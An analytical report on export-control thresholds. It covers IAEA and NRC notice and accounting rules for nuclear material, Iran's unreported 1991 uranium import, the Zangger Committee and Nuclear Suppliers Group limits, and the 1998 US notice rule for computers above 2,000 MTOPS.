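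The wording also leaves a smaller gap, because the adding-up rule applies only to shipments that are each below one effective kilogram. If a country exports 1.5 effective kilograms in March and another 0.5 to the same buyer in April, it must give notice of the first shipment because of its size. On a literal reading, it does not have to give notice of the second, which is too small to qualify alone and is not part of a series of small shipments. The loss is minor, since inspectors already know about the trade, but counting shipments of every size towards the total would avoid it.

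### The American version

The US rule does count all the shipments. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation mentioned in the opening section, an exporter must give notice of any shipment above one effective kilogram to a country without nuclear weapons. It must also give notice of each shipment if it expects to make two or more to the same country within any 90-day period and their total exceeds one effective kilogram.

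Passing the threshold therefore affects the earlier shipments as well as the one that takes the total over it. Suppose an American company plans to send 400 grams of plutonium to the same country on 1 March, 1 April and 1 May. The total passes one effective kilogram only with the May shipment, but the company must give notice of all three, starting before the first one leaves. The invented chip rule in the opening section covered only shipments that brought the running total to the threshold, so the company would not have had to report the first two under that rule.

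A shipment in a series needs notice if it falls within any 90-day period in which the planned total exceeds one effective kilogram. If the same company sent its 400-gram parcels on 1 January, 1 March and 1 May, none would need notice, because no 90-day period would contain more than two of them, or 800 grams. With 600-gram parcels, all three would need notice, because each would share a 90-day period with another, for a total of 1.2 kilograms.

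Because the rule depends on what the exporter "anticipates", it works best for trade under long contracts. An exporter might send 600 grams in January and then receive an unexpected order for another 600 grams in February, when it is too late to give advance notice of the January shipment. The rule does not deal with this case directly, but the sensible reading is that the exporter must give notice of the February shipment. A dishonest exporter could claim that every order was a surprise, but it would still have to give notice of the later shipments, and repeated surprise orders from the same customer would look suspicious.

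The US rule also covers shipments that reach a country "indirectly", so an exporter cannot avoid the count by sending some of the material through a third country. But the rule adds up only what one licensee sends, while the model agreement counts everything that leaves one country for another. Two American companies that each shipped 600 grams of plutonium to the same country in the same month would therefore not have to give notice under the US rule. A rule that companies apply themselves has to work this way, and officials can combine the two companies' figures only if they have other records.

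The companion rule on timing, the NRC's *§ 75.44 Timing of advance notification*, requires notice of exports at least 20 days before packing. The model agreement requires two weeks, and the extra six days presumably give officials time to pass the notice to the IAEA. Importers must give notice at least 12 days before unpacking, which avoids the weak import deadline in paragraph 95. The commission can accept shorter notice for good cause if the full period would delay a shipment.

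American regulators use much lower thresholds for other purposes. A company that sends nuclear material from a facility covered by the US agreement with the IAEA to an American site that the agreement doesn't cover must give notice of any amount, except samples of less than 0.01 effective kilograms each (less than 10 grams for plutonium). A low limit makes sense because the material is leaving the part of the industry that the IAEA can inspect.

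A separate NRC rule for natural uranium, *§ 40.66 Requirements for advance notice of export shipments of natural uranium*, requires a company to give at least 10 days' notice before it transports an export of more than 500 kilograms, or a twentieth of an effective kilogram. The notice goes to the commission's office for nuclear security and incident response, so its main purpose is probably to protect the shipment on the road. The rule shows that exporters can give advance notice for much smaller amounts of natural uranium than the IAEA's threshold requires.

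### Accounting reports for smaller transfers

A shipment below the notice threshold still appears in the IAEA's records. Under the model agreement, each government divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas", zones where operators measure everything that enters and leaves. The government reports each change in a zone's stock to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. These changes include exports and imports of any size. Governments report plutonium and enriched uranium in grams, and natural uranium and thorium in kilograms. They may combine very small items, such as laboratory samples, into a single entry.

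The IAEA needs these small entries because its main check is bookkeeping. For each zone, it takes the stock at the last count, adds what has arrived, subtracts what has left, and compares the result with the stock at the next count. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". Suppose a store begins the year with 40 kilograms of plutonium, receives 6 kilograms and exports three parcels of 900 grams. It should have 43.3 kilograms left. If the operator did not have to record the parcels because they were below the notice threshold, 2.7 kilograms would appear to be missing, about a third of a significant quantity. Enough unrecorded small shipments would make the accounts useless for detecting theft or diversion.

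The IAEA also tries to match each export reported by one country with an import reported by another. Every three months it sends governments a list of the foreign shipments and receipts it could not match, leaving out amounts below about 0.002 of a significant quantity. That cut-off is about 16 grams for plutonium and 20 kilograms for natural uranium, far below the notice thresholds of 1 kilogram and 10 tonnes. Unlike those thresholds, it is the same fraction of a significant quantity for every material.

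The reports arrive much faster than the yearly declarations for industrial chemicals. The IAEA should have a record of a 1 January shipment by 2 March, but by then it is too late for inspectors to check what was in the container.

This delay gives an operator a chance to lie about quantities. The IAEA's glossary lists overstating a shipment as a concealment method. An operator could report an export of 900 grams of plutonium, send 600 and keep the rest, and its own accounts would still balance. Inspectors could measure a shipment above the notice threshold before it was packed, but for a smaller one, detection depends on the buyer, who should measure the delivery and report the difference. A buyer who was helping the operator would report the same false figure.

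Accounting is also less precise in plants that process powders and liquids, because every measurement has some error and material collects in pipes and filters. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.5 per cent when a plutonium fuel plant balances its accounts. For a plant that handles a tonne of plutonium between counts, that is 5 kilograms, so an unrecorded shipment of 900 grams would be hard to detect. In a store that holds only sealed, numbered items, operators can count every item, and none should be missing.

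Two groups of material fall partly outside this system. The first is uranium ore concentrate, or "yellowcake", and other uranium that is not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment. The main accounting rules and paragraph 92 do not apply to it, but governments must tell the IAEA about all imports, and about all exports to countries without nuclear weapons, whatever the quantity. They do not have to report trade for non-nuclear purposes, such as making ceramics, unless they have accepted the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that widens the IAEA's access to information. The model agreement does not require advance notice of yellowcake transfers or set a deadline for reporting them.

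The other group is material that the IAEA has exempted at a government's request. The limit for 4 per cent uranium is 125 kilograms, a fifth of the amount that requires advance notice, provided the country has no other exempted enriched uranium or plutonium. For natural uranium it is 10 tonnes. These limits apply to all exempted material in the country at any one time, so a government cannot exceed them by making several small requests.

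As with chemical transfers, all of these records start with a government's own report. If neither government reports a shipment, inspectors have to find the material or notice that some is missing elsewhere. Iran left a 1991 import of natural uranium out of its reports, and the shipment was also below the threshold for advance notice.

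## Iran's unreported uranium import of 1991

In 1991 Iran imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds from China and did not tell the IAEA. The agency later asked the supplier about the sale repeatedly, but received confirmation only shortly before its Director General visited Iran in February 2003. Iranian officials then admitted the purchase. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), submitted to its governing board that June, describes the case, and later reports under the same title add details.

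The June report refers to the seller only as the "supplier State". The Los Angeles Times, in *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*, identified China as the source of one of the compounds, uranium hexafluoride. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* describes China as the widely acknowledged supplier of another, uranium dioxide.

### From 1.8 tonnes to 0.13 effective kilograms

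The three compounds come from successive stages in preparing uranium for enrichment. A conversion plant purifies uranium and makes uranium dioxide (UO2), which is also used in most reactor fuel. The plant then converts the dioxide into uranium tetrafluoride (UF4), and the tetrafluoride into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which becomes a gas when heated and can be fed into centrifuges. Uranium tetrafluoride is also the usual starting material for uranium metal.

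Only the uranium in each compound counts towards the effective kilogram. A uranium atom weighs about 238 units, a fluorine atom 19 and an oxygen atom 16. A UF6 molecule therefore weighs 238 + 6 × 19 = 352 units, and its uranium share is 238/352, or 67.6 per cent. The table applies this method to all three compounds, using the exact weights in the IAEA's November 2003 report.

| Compound | Weight imported | Share that is uranium | Uranium content |
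|---|---|---|---|
| UF6 | 1,005 kg | 67.6% | 679.6 kg |
| UF4 | 402 kg | 75.8% | 304.7 kg |
| UO2 | 401.5 kg | 88.2% | 353.9 kg |
| Total | 1,808.5 kg | | 1,338.2 kg |

Multiplying 1,338.2 kilograms by 0.0001, the factor for natural uranium, gives 0.134 effective kilograms, which agrees with the IAEA's figure of 0.13. Using the full weight of the compounds by mistake would give 0.18.

The duty to give advance notice begins above one effective kilogram, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and the import was about 13 per cent of that. The three-month count made no difference, because all three compounds together were still far below the threshold. Iran could have bought seven times as much without giving advance notice, so there is no reason to think it chose the amount to stay below the threshold. The orders, of roughly 1,000, 400 and 400 kilograms, look more like a buyer's estimate of what its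 laboratories would need.

### What Iran did with the uranium

In 1982 Iran had imported 531 tonnes of yellowcake, which contained more than 300 times as much uranium as the 1991 shipment. But a laboratory has to purify and convert yellowcake before it can practise the later steps. The 1991 purchase gave Iranian scientists ready-made material for several of those steps at once, which is probably why they wanted it.

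Iran used the tetrafluoride most heavily, turning 376.6 of the 402 kilograms into uranium metal by 2000 in 113 experiments at an undeclared laboratory in Tehran. The IAEA asked what the metal was for, since neither Iran's light-water reactors nor its planned heavy-water reactors needed metal fuel. According to the IAEA's August 2003 report, Iran replied that in the early 1990s it had not yet decided which type of reactor to build, and that a metal production line could also supply radiation shielding. In October 2003 Iran said the metal was also meant for a programme to enrich uranium with lasers. The laser group had received about 2 kilograms of it for evaluation.

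Scientists also dissolved some of the uranium dioxide in nitric acid to test a purification process for a conversion plant at Esfahan, and made some into pellets to test chemical processes for a radioisotope plant. Together, these two uses took 44 kilograms. The Esfahan plant's planned output was about 200 tonnes of hexafluoride a year, so experiments with a few dozen kilograms helped to prepare for production thousands of times larger. For months, Iran denied testing the harder conversion steps with nuclear material. In October 2003 it acknowledged using 2.7 kilograms of the dioxide to make tetrafluoride, and 9.43 kilograms of the imported tetrafluoride to make about 6.5 kilograms of hexafluoride.

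Almost all the imported hexafluoride stayed in one large cylinder. In March 2003, inspectors found that 1.9 kilograms were missing from two smaller ones. Iranian officials blamed leaking valves, and later suggested that the material had evaporated in a storeroom where summer temperatures reached 55°C. The IAEA's experts did not accept this. They had also concluded that Iran could not have developed its centrifuges as far as it had without testing them on hexafluoride. In October, Iran admitted that it had used the 1.9 kilograms to test centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, between 1999 and 2002. By its account, the last tests raised the uranium-235 content from the natural 0.7 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

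The missing hexafluoride contained about 1.3 kilograms of uranium, or 0.00013 effective kilograms. That is roughly one eight-thousandth of the amount that requires advance notice, but it was enough to begin testing enrichment equipment. Iran also failed to report a 1993 import of 50 kilograms of natural uranium metal, or 0.005 effective kilograms, and used 30 kilograms of it in laser enrichment experiments.

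The effective kilogram better indicates how close the material was to being usable in a bomb. The 1991 import contained about 9.5 kilograms of uranium-235, well short of the 25 kilograms in a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, and no enrichment plant could have extracted all of it. The IAEA agreed that the quantities were not large and that the material would need further processing before anyone could use it in a weapon, but added in a footnote that the quantities were "not insignificant" for research and development. A country needs much less uranium to learn how to convert and enrich it than to make a weapon, so a threshold based on the amount needed for a weapon will miss much of the material useful for learning.

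In November 2003 the IAEA said it had so far found no evidence that Iran's undeclared material and activities, including the experiments, were related to a weapons programme, but that it needed more time to decide whether the programme was exclusively peaceful. By January 2006 Iran had shown inspectors a 15-page document on turning uranium hexafluoride into metal and casting uranium into hemispheres, which the IAEA connected with weapon components. Iran said its foreign suppliers had sent the document without being asked, according to an IAEA brief attached to Annan (2006), *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General*.

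### The dispute over Articles 34 and 95

Iran said the import had been too small to report. In a letter of 26 February 2003, it told the IAEA that it had read Articles 34(c) and 95 of its safeguards agreement as requiring reports only for imports of more than one effective kilogram.

In the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), Article 95 is Iran's version of paragraph 95 of the model agreement, the rule on advance notice of imports. Under Article 34(c), uranium pure enough for fuel or enrichment becomes subject to the agreement's other safeguards procedures when it enters Iran, whatever its weight.

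Those procedures include accounting reports. Article 63 required Iran to report the import within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurred. Even if the uranium had arrived on the last day of 1991, the report would have been due by 30 January 1992. Iran submitted it on 15 April 2003, more than eleven years late.

The IAEA replied that Iran had to report all material covered by Article 34(c), and that Article 95 "simply imposes an additional requirement" of advance notice for larger imports. Iran was therefore right that it did not have to announce the shipment beforehand, but it still had to report it.

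Other parts of the agreement support the IAEA's reading:

- Article 98 lists imports among the stock changes that a government must report, and sets no minimum amount.
- Article 65 lets a government combine small changes, such as transfers of laboratory samples, into one entry. It would not need this option if small changes went unreported.
- Article 37 lets Iran ask the IAEA to exempt up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or one effective kilogram, from safeguards. Iran's reading would in practice have given it this exemption without asking.
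- Article 34(b) requires Iran to report imports of yellowcake for nuclear use in any quantity. On Iran's reading, it would have had to report a drum of yellowcake but not a cylinder of hexafluoride ready for enrichment.

An official could still have made the mistake honestly, because Article 95 appears under the heading "Transfers into Iran", where someone checking the rules on imports would look, while the accounting duty has to be pieced together from several articles. But Iran's record makes this less likely. In 1977 it imported 70 kilograms of depleted uranium compounds, less than a hundredth of an effective kilogram, and in 1978 it asked the IAEA to exempt them from safeguards. Iranian officials therefore knew, at least then, that the agency's rules applied to very small amounts. A misreading of Article 95 also could not explain why Iran failed to report the later experiments or declare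 the laboratory where most of them took place.

In a statement to the IAEA's board in June 2003, Iran (2003) referred to "subtle differences in the interpretation" of the two articles. It also argued that 0.13 effective kilograms was far below the agency's "inspection thresholds", such as 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures are in different units, and the corresponding figure for natural uranium is 10 tonnes. The import was only 13 per cent of that, but the reporting duty had no minimum, so the size of the import was irrelevant.

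Iran also accused its critics of double standards, pointing out that in 2002 the IAEA had not fully met its inspection goals for quantity at 34 facilities in 15 countries. Those cases were different because the agency already knew about the facilities. At some reactors, for example, operators had loaded spent fuel into shipping casks before inspectors could verify it. In Iran, inspectors could not check the uranium for more than a decade because nobody had told them where it was.

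Kerr's *IAEA Presses Iran to Comply With Nuclear Safeguards* noted that the board expressed concern that month about Iran's reporting failures but did not say that Iran had violated its agreement. The agency's staff had been more direct, writing in the June report that Iran had "failed to meet its obligations". The IAEA's November 2004 report listed the 1991 import first among all the failures identified by then.

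### Proving the breach and finding the shipment

The accounting rule made the breach easy to prove once the IAEA knew about the import. The agency needed only to establish that the uranium had arrived, that it was pure enough to fall under Article 34(c), and that Iran had not reported it. It did not have to show that the shipment was large or had a military purpose, or that Iran had divided it to avoid notice. If Article 95 had been the only rule on imports, Iran would have had no duty to report this one.

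The accounting rule did not reveal the shipment. Comparing exporters' and importers' reports can expose an unreported import only if the exporter has reported it. China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, and its voluntary 1991 promise to notify the IAEA of nuclear exports applied only above one effective kilogram, so it would not have covered this sale. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman later said that China had reported its cooperation with Iran to the agency, according to The Jerusalem Post. That may be true of the cooperation in general, but the IAEA's account suggests that confirmation of this shipment came late and only under questioning.

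A lower threshold in Article 95 would probably not have helped much, because a government that left an import out of its compulsory accounts would probably have failed to give advance notice too. Lowering the threshold for exporters had a better chance of working, because China could have reported the sale even if Iran did not. A drafter who wants to catch small, undeclared transfers should therefore require both sides to report them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for Schedule 1 chemicals.

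The delay also limited what inspectors could check. They could weigh the cylinders and analyse the remaining compounds, but Iran had disposed of some waste from the dioxide experiments near Qom, where the IAEA could not verify it. Iran had no detailed accounting reports for the centrifuge tests, and the man who had run them offered his personal notebooks instead. In 2004 the agency concluded that a precise account of the uranium was impossible because records were lacking and the conversion experiments, some of which had used the 1991 material, had taken place too long ago. Inspectors could only judge whether Iran's story was consistent with the remaining equipment and material.

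## Nuclear suppliers' yearly limits for each recipient country

Iran's 1991 purchase contained 1,338 kilograms of natural uranium, too little to require advance notice to the IAEA but well above another limit. Exporting governments now apply supply conditions once they send any one country 500 kilograms of natural uranium in a calendar year. The recipient must meet these conditions, mainly IAEA safeguards (the agency's system of accounts and inspections), before the exporter may ship the material. Reaching the limit does not oblige the exporter to notify anyone.

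### Who sets the limits

Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment and materials specially made for processing or producing it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. It sets no minimum amount. In 1971, fifteen governments began meeting in Vienna under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger to agree how to apply the article. The Zangger Committee now has 39 members, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026). Its decisions are not legally binding, and each member applies them through its own export law. The committee's "trigger list", which the IAEA publishes as INFCIRC/209, names the items whose export triggers safeguards.

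The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device and showed that a country could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. Its guidelines (INFCIRC/254, Part 1) contain the same yearly limits and aren't binding either.

The Zangger Committee's conditions apply to countries outside the treaty, chiefly India, Israel and Pakistan. These countries must promise not to use the material they receive in nuclear explosives and must accept safeguards on it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) cover every country that the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state, and normally require safeguards on all of the recipient's peaceful nuclear material, whoever supplied it. The recipient must also protect the supplied material against theft and obtain similar promises from anyone it passes the material on to.

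The Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) is a binding agreement between a country and the IAEA. Its thresholds trigger reports to the agency and place no conditions on the sale.

### The amounts

The table combines the Zangger Committee's current list, from the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's matching limits and the Additional Protocol's export thresholds. "Special fissionable material" means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Deuterium is a heavy form of hydrogen found in heavy water. Either heavy water or very pure graphite allows a reactor to run on natural uranium.

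| Item | Unit | Amount | Counting period | Counted recipient | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supplier guidelines** | | | | | |
| Special fissionable material | Effective grams | 50 or more | Calendar year | Country | Supply condition |
| Natural uranium | Kilograms | 500 or more | Calendar year | Country | Supply condition |
| Depleted uranium | Kilograms | 1,000 or more | Calendar year | Country | Supply condition |
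| Thorium | Kilograms | 1,000 or more | Calendar year | Country | Supply condition |
| Deuterium and heavy water for reactors | Kilograms of deuterium | More than 200 | Calendar year | Country | Supply condition |
| Graphite for reactors | Kilograms | More than 1 | None | None | Supply condition |
| **Additional Protocol** | | | | | |
| Impure uranium for non-nuclear use | Tonnes | More than 10 | One shipment, or a year's smaller ones | Country | Yearly report |
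| Impure thorium for non-nuclear use | Tonnes | More than 20 | One shipment, or a year's smaller ones | Country | Yearly report |
| Deuterium and heavy water for reactors | Kilograms of deuterium | More than 200 | Any 12 months | Country | Quarterly report |
| Graphite for reactors | Tonnes | More than 30 | Any 12 months | Country | Quarterly report |

The suppliers' first four limits all equal 0.05 effective kilograms, a twentieth of the amount that requires advance notice to the IAEA. For natural uranium, this is 500 kilograms multiplied by a factor of 0.0001. For depleted uranium and for thorium, it is 1,000 kilograms multiplied by 0.00005. For special fissionable material, the limit is 50 effective grams, which is 50 grams of plutonium, 62 grams of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, or about 31 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 per cent.

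Although the limits are equal, the guidelines list them separately and do not tell governments to add them together. Read naturally, they would let a country receive just under the limit for each of the four materials from one supplier in the same year, for a total of nearly 0.2 effective kilograms.

The deuterium limit applies only to the weight of the deuterium atoms, which make up about a fifth of the weight of heavy water. A supplier can therefore send a country almost a tonne of heavy water a year before the conditions apply.

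The Additional Protocol's first two thresholds cover the non-nuclear trade that the IAEA's older rules leave out. They apply to material that has "not reached the composition and purity suitable for fuel fabrication" or enrichment (protocol text published by the UK government, 2018). Governments must report any export above 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium, as well as successive smaller exports to the same country that together exceed that amount in a year. An exporter that sends one country 4 tonnes of uranium in February, June and October must report all three shipments, because they total 12 tonnes. The report is due by 15 May of the following year, so the IAEA may not learn of the February shipment for 15 months.

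### Exports that the limits leave out

Some exports are exempt from the suppliers' conditions in any quantity. Plutonium, for example, is exempt if more than 80 per cent of it is plutonium-238, since this isotope is mainly useful as a source of heat. Uranium and thorium are also exempt if the exporting government is satisfied that they will be used only for non-nuclear purposes, such as making alloys.

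The exemption for non-nuclear uses could have let buyers evade the limits by saying that uranium was for ceramics and then using it for something else. In October 1993, 23 governments told the IAEA that they would narrow the exemption. Their letter, in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1994), covers material meant for a non-nuclear use that has not yet reached its final form. This material travels under safeguards if a buyer could still practicably recover the uranium or thorium and the year's total is above the usual limit. The safeguards can end once the material enters the non-nuclear process or nobody can practicably recover it any longer. The Zangger Committee's 2025 text neither repeats nor withdraws this commitment.

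### Why suppliers count by country and by year

The guidelines describe small amounts of equipment, graphite and heavy water as "insignificant for practical purposes", but give no reason for the limits on nuclear material. The limits are probably meant to let minor sales go ahead without diplomacy. A hospital might want a container shielded with depleted uranium, or a laboratory might want a few grams of thorium. Without a minimum, each order from a country outside the treaty would need a government promise and an arrangement for IAEA inspections, which could take far more work than the sale was worth.

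Counting by country makes sense because the conditions apply to countries, whose governments sign the safeguards agreements. A government that wants uranium for a weapons programme can also collect it from several buyers on its territory.

Counting over a year catches slow purchases that the IAEA's three-month count would miss. Suppose a supplier sends one country 400 kilograms of natural uranium every January, April, July and October. With a 500-kilogram limit counted over three months, none of these shipments would be subject to conditions, although they total 1.6 tonnes a year. With a yearly count, the total passes the limit in April.

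By then the January shipment has already left, and the guidelines do not explain what to do about it. The US notice rule for nuclear exports avoids this problem by requiring the exporter to consider the shipments it expects to make. A licensing office could also avoid it by asking each applicant what else it plans to send that year, and imposing the conditions from the start if the expected total exceeds the limit.

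### What the exporting government must know

To apply these limits, a government must add up how much of each material all its companies have sent to each country since 1 January, because each company knows only its own sales. For enriched uranium, it also needs to know the enrichment level, and for graphite and heavy water, whether the buyer will use them in a reactor.

The limits spare officials from negotiating safeguards on small exports, but governments still have to record every export. Without those records, they cannot tell when a recipient country's total for the year passes the limit.

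If a German company sends 300 kilograms of natural uranium to a trader in a second country, who sends it on to a third, Germany's tally for the third country will be too low unless officials know about the resale. The guidelines allow resale only with similar promises, but this condition does not apply to shipments below the limits.

### Changes to the thresholds

The limits for uranium, thorium and special fissionable material have not changed since at least 1992, when they appeared in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1992), but the counting period has. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2013) used a period of 12 months. Its 2016 revision replaced this with "one calendar year (1 Jan – 31 Dec)", and the Zangger Committee's list had the same wording by February 2017. The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic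 of Korea* (2016) includes a table comparing the old and new texts, but no reason is given beside the entry for deuterium. The new period is probably easier to administer, since a licensing office can keep one running total and reset it each January, but it allows an exporter to split a large order across the new year.

A larger change affected the zirconium tubes that hold fuel inside a reactor. In 1992 the guidelines covered them only above 500 kilograms in any 12 months. By 2013 the limit was 10 kilograms and no longer applied to a 12-month total. An exporter could now try to split an order into 10-kilogram parcels, but would need 50 of them to deliver the 500 kilograms that could once be exported without conditions.

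The graphite limit works in the same way. A buyer who wanted 30 tonnes without conditions would need at least 30,000 separate shipments of a kilogram each. If a threshold is low enough compared with the amount that matters, splitting becomes impractical and the rule doesn't need a counting period. A low threshold also covers far more ordinary sales, so suppliers have restricted the control to graphite for nuclear reactors. The Zangger Committee clarified this restriction in 2020 and made a similar change for deuterium and heavy water in November 2025. Its letter gives technical reasons for some of the other 2025 changes, but for this one it gives only the general aim of defining its members' shared standard more clearly.

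The Additional Protocol's threshold for graphite is still 30 tonnes. An exporter could therefore send a country 29 tonnes in a year, 29,000 times the suppliers' limit, without having to report it to the IAEA under the protocol.

### Several suppliers and one recipient

Each government counts only its own exports, so a country can stay below the limit with every supplier and still receive a large total. Three suppliers that each sent 446 kilograms of natural uranium in the same year could provide the 1,338 kilograms that Iran bought in 1991, and none would have to impose conditions. A single company could do this through subsidiaries in three countries, because each subsidiary's exports would count towards a different government's tally.

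If all 39 members of the Zangger Committee sent one country just under 500 kilograms of natural uranium in a year, it would receive about 19.5 tonnes, nearly twice the IAEA's significant quantity of 10 tonnes. For plutonium, the total would be just under 2 kilograms, or about a quarter of a significant quantity. These totals are unrealistic, since few members sell either material and a buyer who approached all of them would attract attention. But they show that the limits protect better against a country accumulating plutonium than against it accumulating natural uranium.

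The gap does little harm for most recipients, because a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has to account to the IAEA for most small shipments anyway. It matters more for countries outside the treaty, where small shipments can arrive without inspection. Even there, a few hundred kilograms of natural uranium would add little to the programmes of India and Pakistan, which mine their own, but would matter more to a country just starting to experiment with conversion and enrichment.

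Suppliers already share some information. By 1990, members of the Zangger Committee were sending one another confidential reports each April on their exports, or export licences, to countries outside the treaty. These reports could show that several members had supplied the same buyer, but only after the material had arrived. They may also omit exports below the limits, because members disregard those when they apply the committee's procedures.

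The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a faster system for refusals. When one member refuses to sell certain equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses, it notifies the others, and they consult it before approving a similar sale. The group's description of its work, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), also states that the group does not decide on licences collectively or limit total supply. Members can share every refusal because refusals are fairly rare. To catch purchases spread across suppliers, they would have to share every small sale before approving it, which would bring back much of the work that the limits were meant to save. They could reduce that work by sharing only sales that take a supplier's yearly total for one country past, say, half the limit. That would have caught the three shipments of 446 kilograms, but it would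 miss six shipments of 223 kilograms.

Sharing among members would also miss sales by non-members. Namibia, Niger and Uzbekistan all mine uranium, but none belongs to the Zangger Committee, and none was among the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 48 members in 2016.

The importing country, by contrast, can add up its purchases on its own. Under the Additional Protocol's rules for impure uranium and thorium meant for non-nuclear use, exporters count what they send to each country in a year, and importers count what they receive from all suppliers. If three suppliers each send 4 tonnes of uranium to the same country, none of them has to report its sale, but the importer has to report all 12 tonnes. The importer's report closes the gap only if the importer is honest and has accepted the protocol. Israel and Pakistan have not accepted it.

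## The United States notice rule for exports of fast computers from 1998

From February 1998, an American company had to notify the Commerce Department before exporting a computer that scored above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to any country on a US list of about 50 countries of concern. The list included China, Russia and the main countries subject to the Zangger Committee's conditions (India, Israel and Pakistan). Officials had ten days to object. If any official objected, the company needed a licence for that sale. Otherwise, it could ship the computer.

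The Intel 386, a personal computer chip of the late 1980s, scored about 6 MTOPS. A higher score means greater raw speed. But the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, cautioned in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) that the score does not show how fast a machine will do a particular job.

### Why Congress wanted notices

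In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell any computer to close allies in Tier 1 and almost none to countries such as Iran and North Korea in Tier 4. Companies selling to Tier 3, the countries of concern, needed a licence for computers above 7,000 MTOPS if the buyer was civilian and above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was involved in military or weapons work. For computers between those two figures, each exporter had to decide for itself which kind of buyer it had.

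Exporters sometimes got this wrong or did not look closely. Several fast computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without a licence, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999). Congress responded by adding a notice requirement to its yearly defence law. President Clinton signed the law on 18 November 1997 after twice threatening a veto, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

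### How a notice worked

The Commerce Department's export-control agency, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, put the law into effect on 3 February 1998. Its rule, *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998), required exporters to fill in the ordinary licence application form but mark its purpose as "other". The bureau estimated that this took 52.5 minutes. Within 24 hours of registering the form, it passed the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. These agencies had nine days to object in writing. They could not pause the waiting period to ask for more information, although the bureau did not start it until the form was complete. Without an objection, the exporter could ship on the eleventh day.

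The exporter also had to report the shipment within 30 days, giving the buyer's address and the computer's model or serial number. Congress required Commerce officials to check every computer above the threshold after delivery, and they needed these details to find each one.

The rule applied to each computer separately and did not add up exports over time or by recipient. A company could send one buyer twenty computers of 1,900 MTOPS each without giving notice. However, an exporter had to give notice of parts if it knew they would raise a previously exported computer above 2,000 MTOPS. This stopped an exporter from avoiding notice by selling a smaller computer and knowingly upgrading it later, but the buyer could still get the extra processors from someone else.

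### The first 938 notices

GAO counted 938 notices between 3 February 1998 and 19 March 1999, more than two a day. Agencies let 828 of the exports go ahead and objected to 101. Commerce returned the other nine notices as incomplete.

| Destination | Notices | Objections | Share that drew an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 503 | 59 | 12% |
| Israel | 95 | 10 | 11% |
| Russia | 94 | 3 | 3% |
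| India | 39 | 21 | 54% |
| All others | 207 | 8 | 4% |

The high rate for India mainly reflects the sanctions that followed its nuclear tests in May 1998. For China, the most frequent concern was telecommunications companies, which arms control officials believed had close ties to the military. The State Department also objected to two sales to Chinese public security bodies on foreign policy and human rights grounds, although Commerce disputed that the rule allowed such objections.

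An objection usually ended the sale. Of the 101 notices that became licence applications, Commerce approved 16, with conditions, and refused 6. It returned the other 79 without a decision, which blocked the export unless the company applied again. Some exporters had missed a 30-day deadline to supply more information, and some buyers had cancelled or changed their orders. In some cases the exporter withdrew the application and legally sent computers below 2,000 MTOPS instead. The rule had stopped the buyer from getting the faster computer, but officials received no advance notice of the slower ones.

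### Checks after delivery

American companies exported 390 computers above the threshold to Tier 3 countries in the year to 17 November 1998, and officials had completed checks on only 104 of them (27 per cent). China had received 191, of which officials had checked one. China did not allow visits to check the computers until June 1998, and afterwards allowed them only under an arrangement that depended on a Chinese end-user certificate. US rules did not require exporters to obtain this certificate for unlicensed sales until early 1999, so officials still could not check 82 computers shipped after the arrangement began.

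All 104 completed checks were favourable, but a favourable result meant only that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the terms of the export. An official visiting a site could more easily confirm that a computer was there than find out what its owner ran on it. In one case still open, officials found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

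Commerce complained that the checks took enforcement staff away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers grew faster and cheaper. GAO replied that the department could not name a check it had missed for this reason and had no analysis of when the work would become unmanageable. But Commerce was right that the workload would grow, because a fixed threshold covers more computers every year and each one required another visit.

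### Whether the notices were useful

GAO's main evidence for the notices was nine proposed sales to buyers who had already received fast computers without a licence. Agencies objected to all nine once they saw the buyers' names. Commerce pointed out that these cases were only 2.61 per cent of the earlier unlicensed exports. GAO accepted that the share was small but argued that the notices were identifying suspect buyers, as Congress had intended.

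GAO's argument is stronger. A screening rule can be worthwhile even if it stops few sales, and most of these buyers were probably harmless. The notices also improved the government's records, which GAO had found in 1998 to be incomplete on such exports. But an objection shows only that officials were worried about a buyer. GAO did not establish how many of the 101 buyers would have misused the computers, or how many got similar machines another way.

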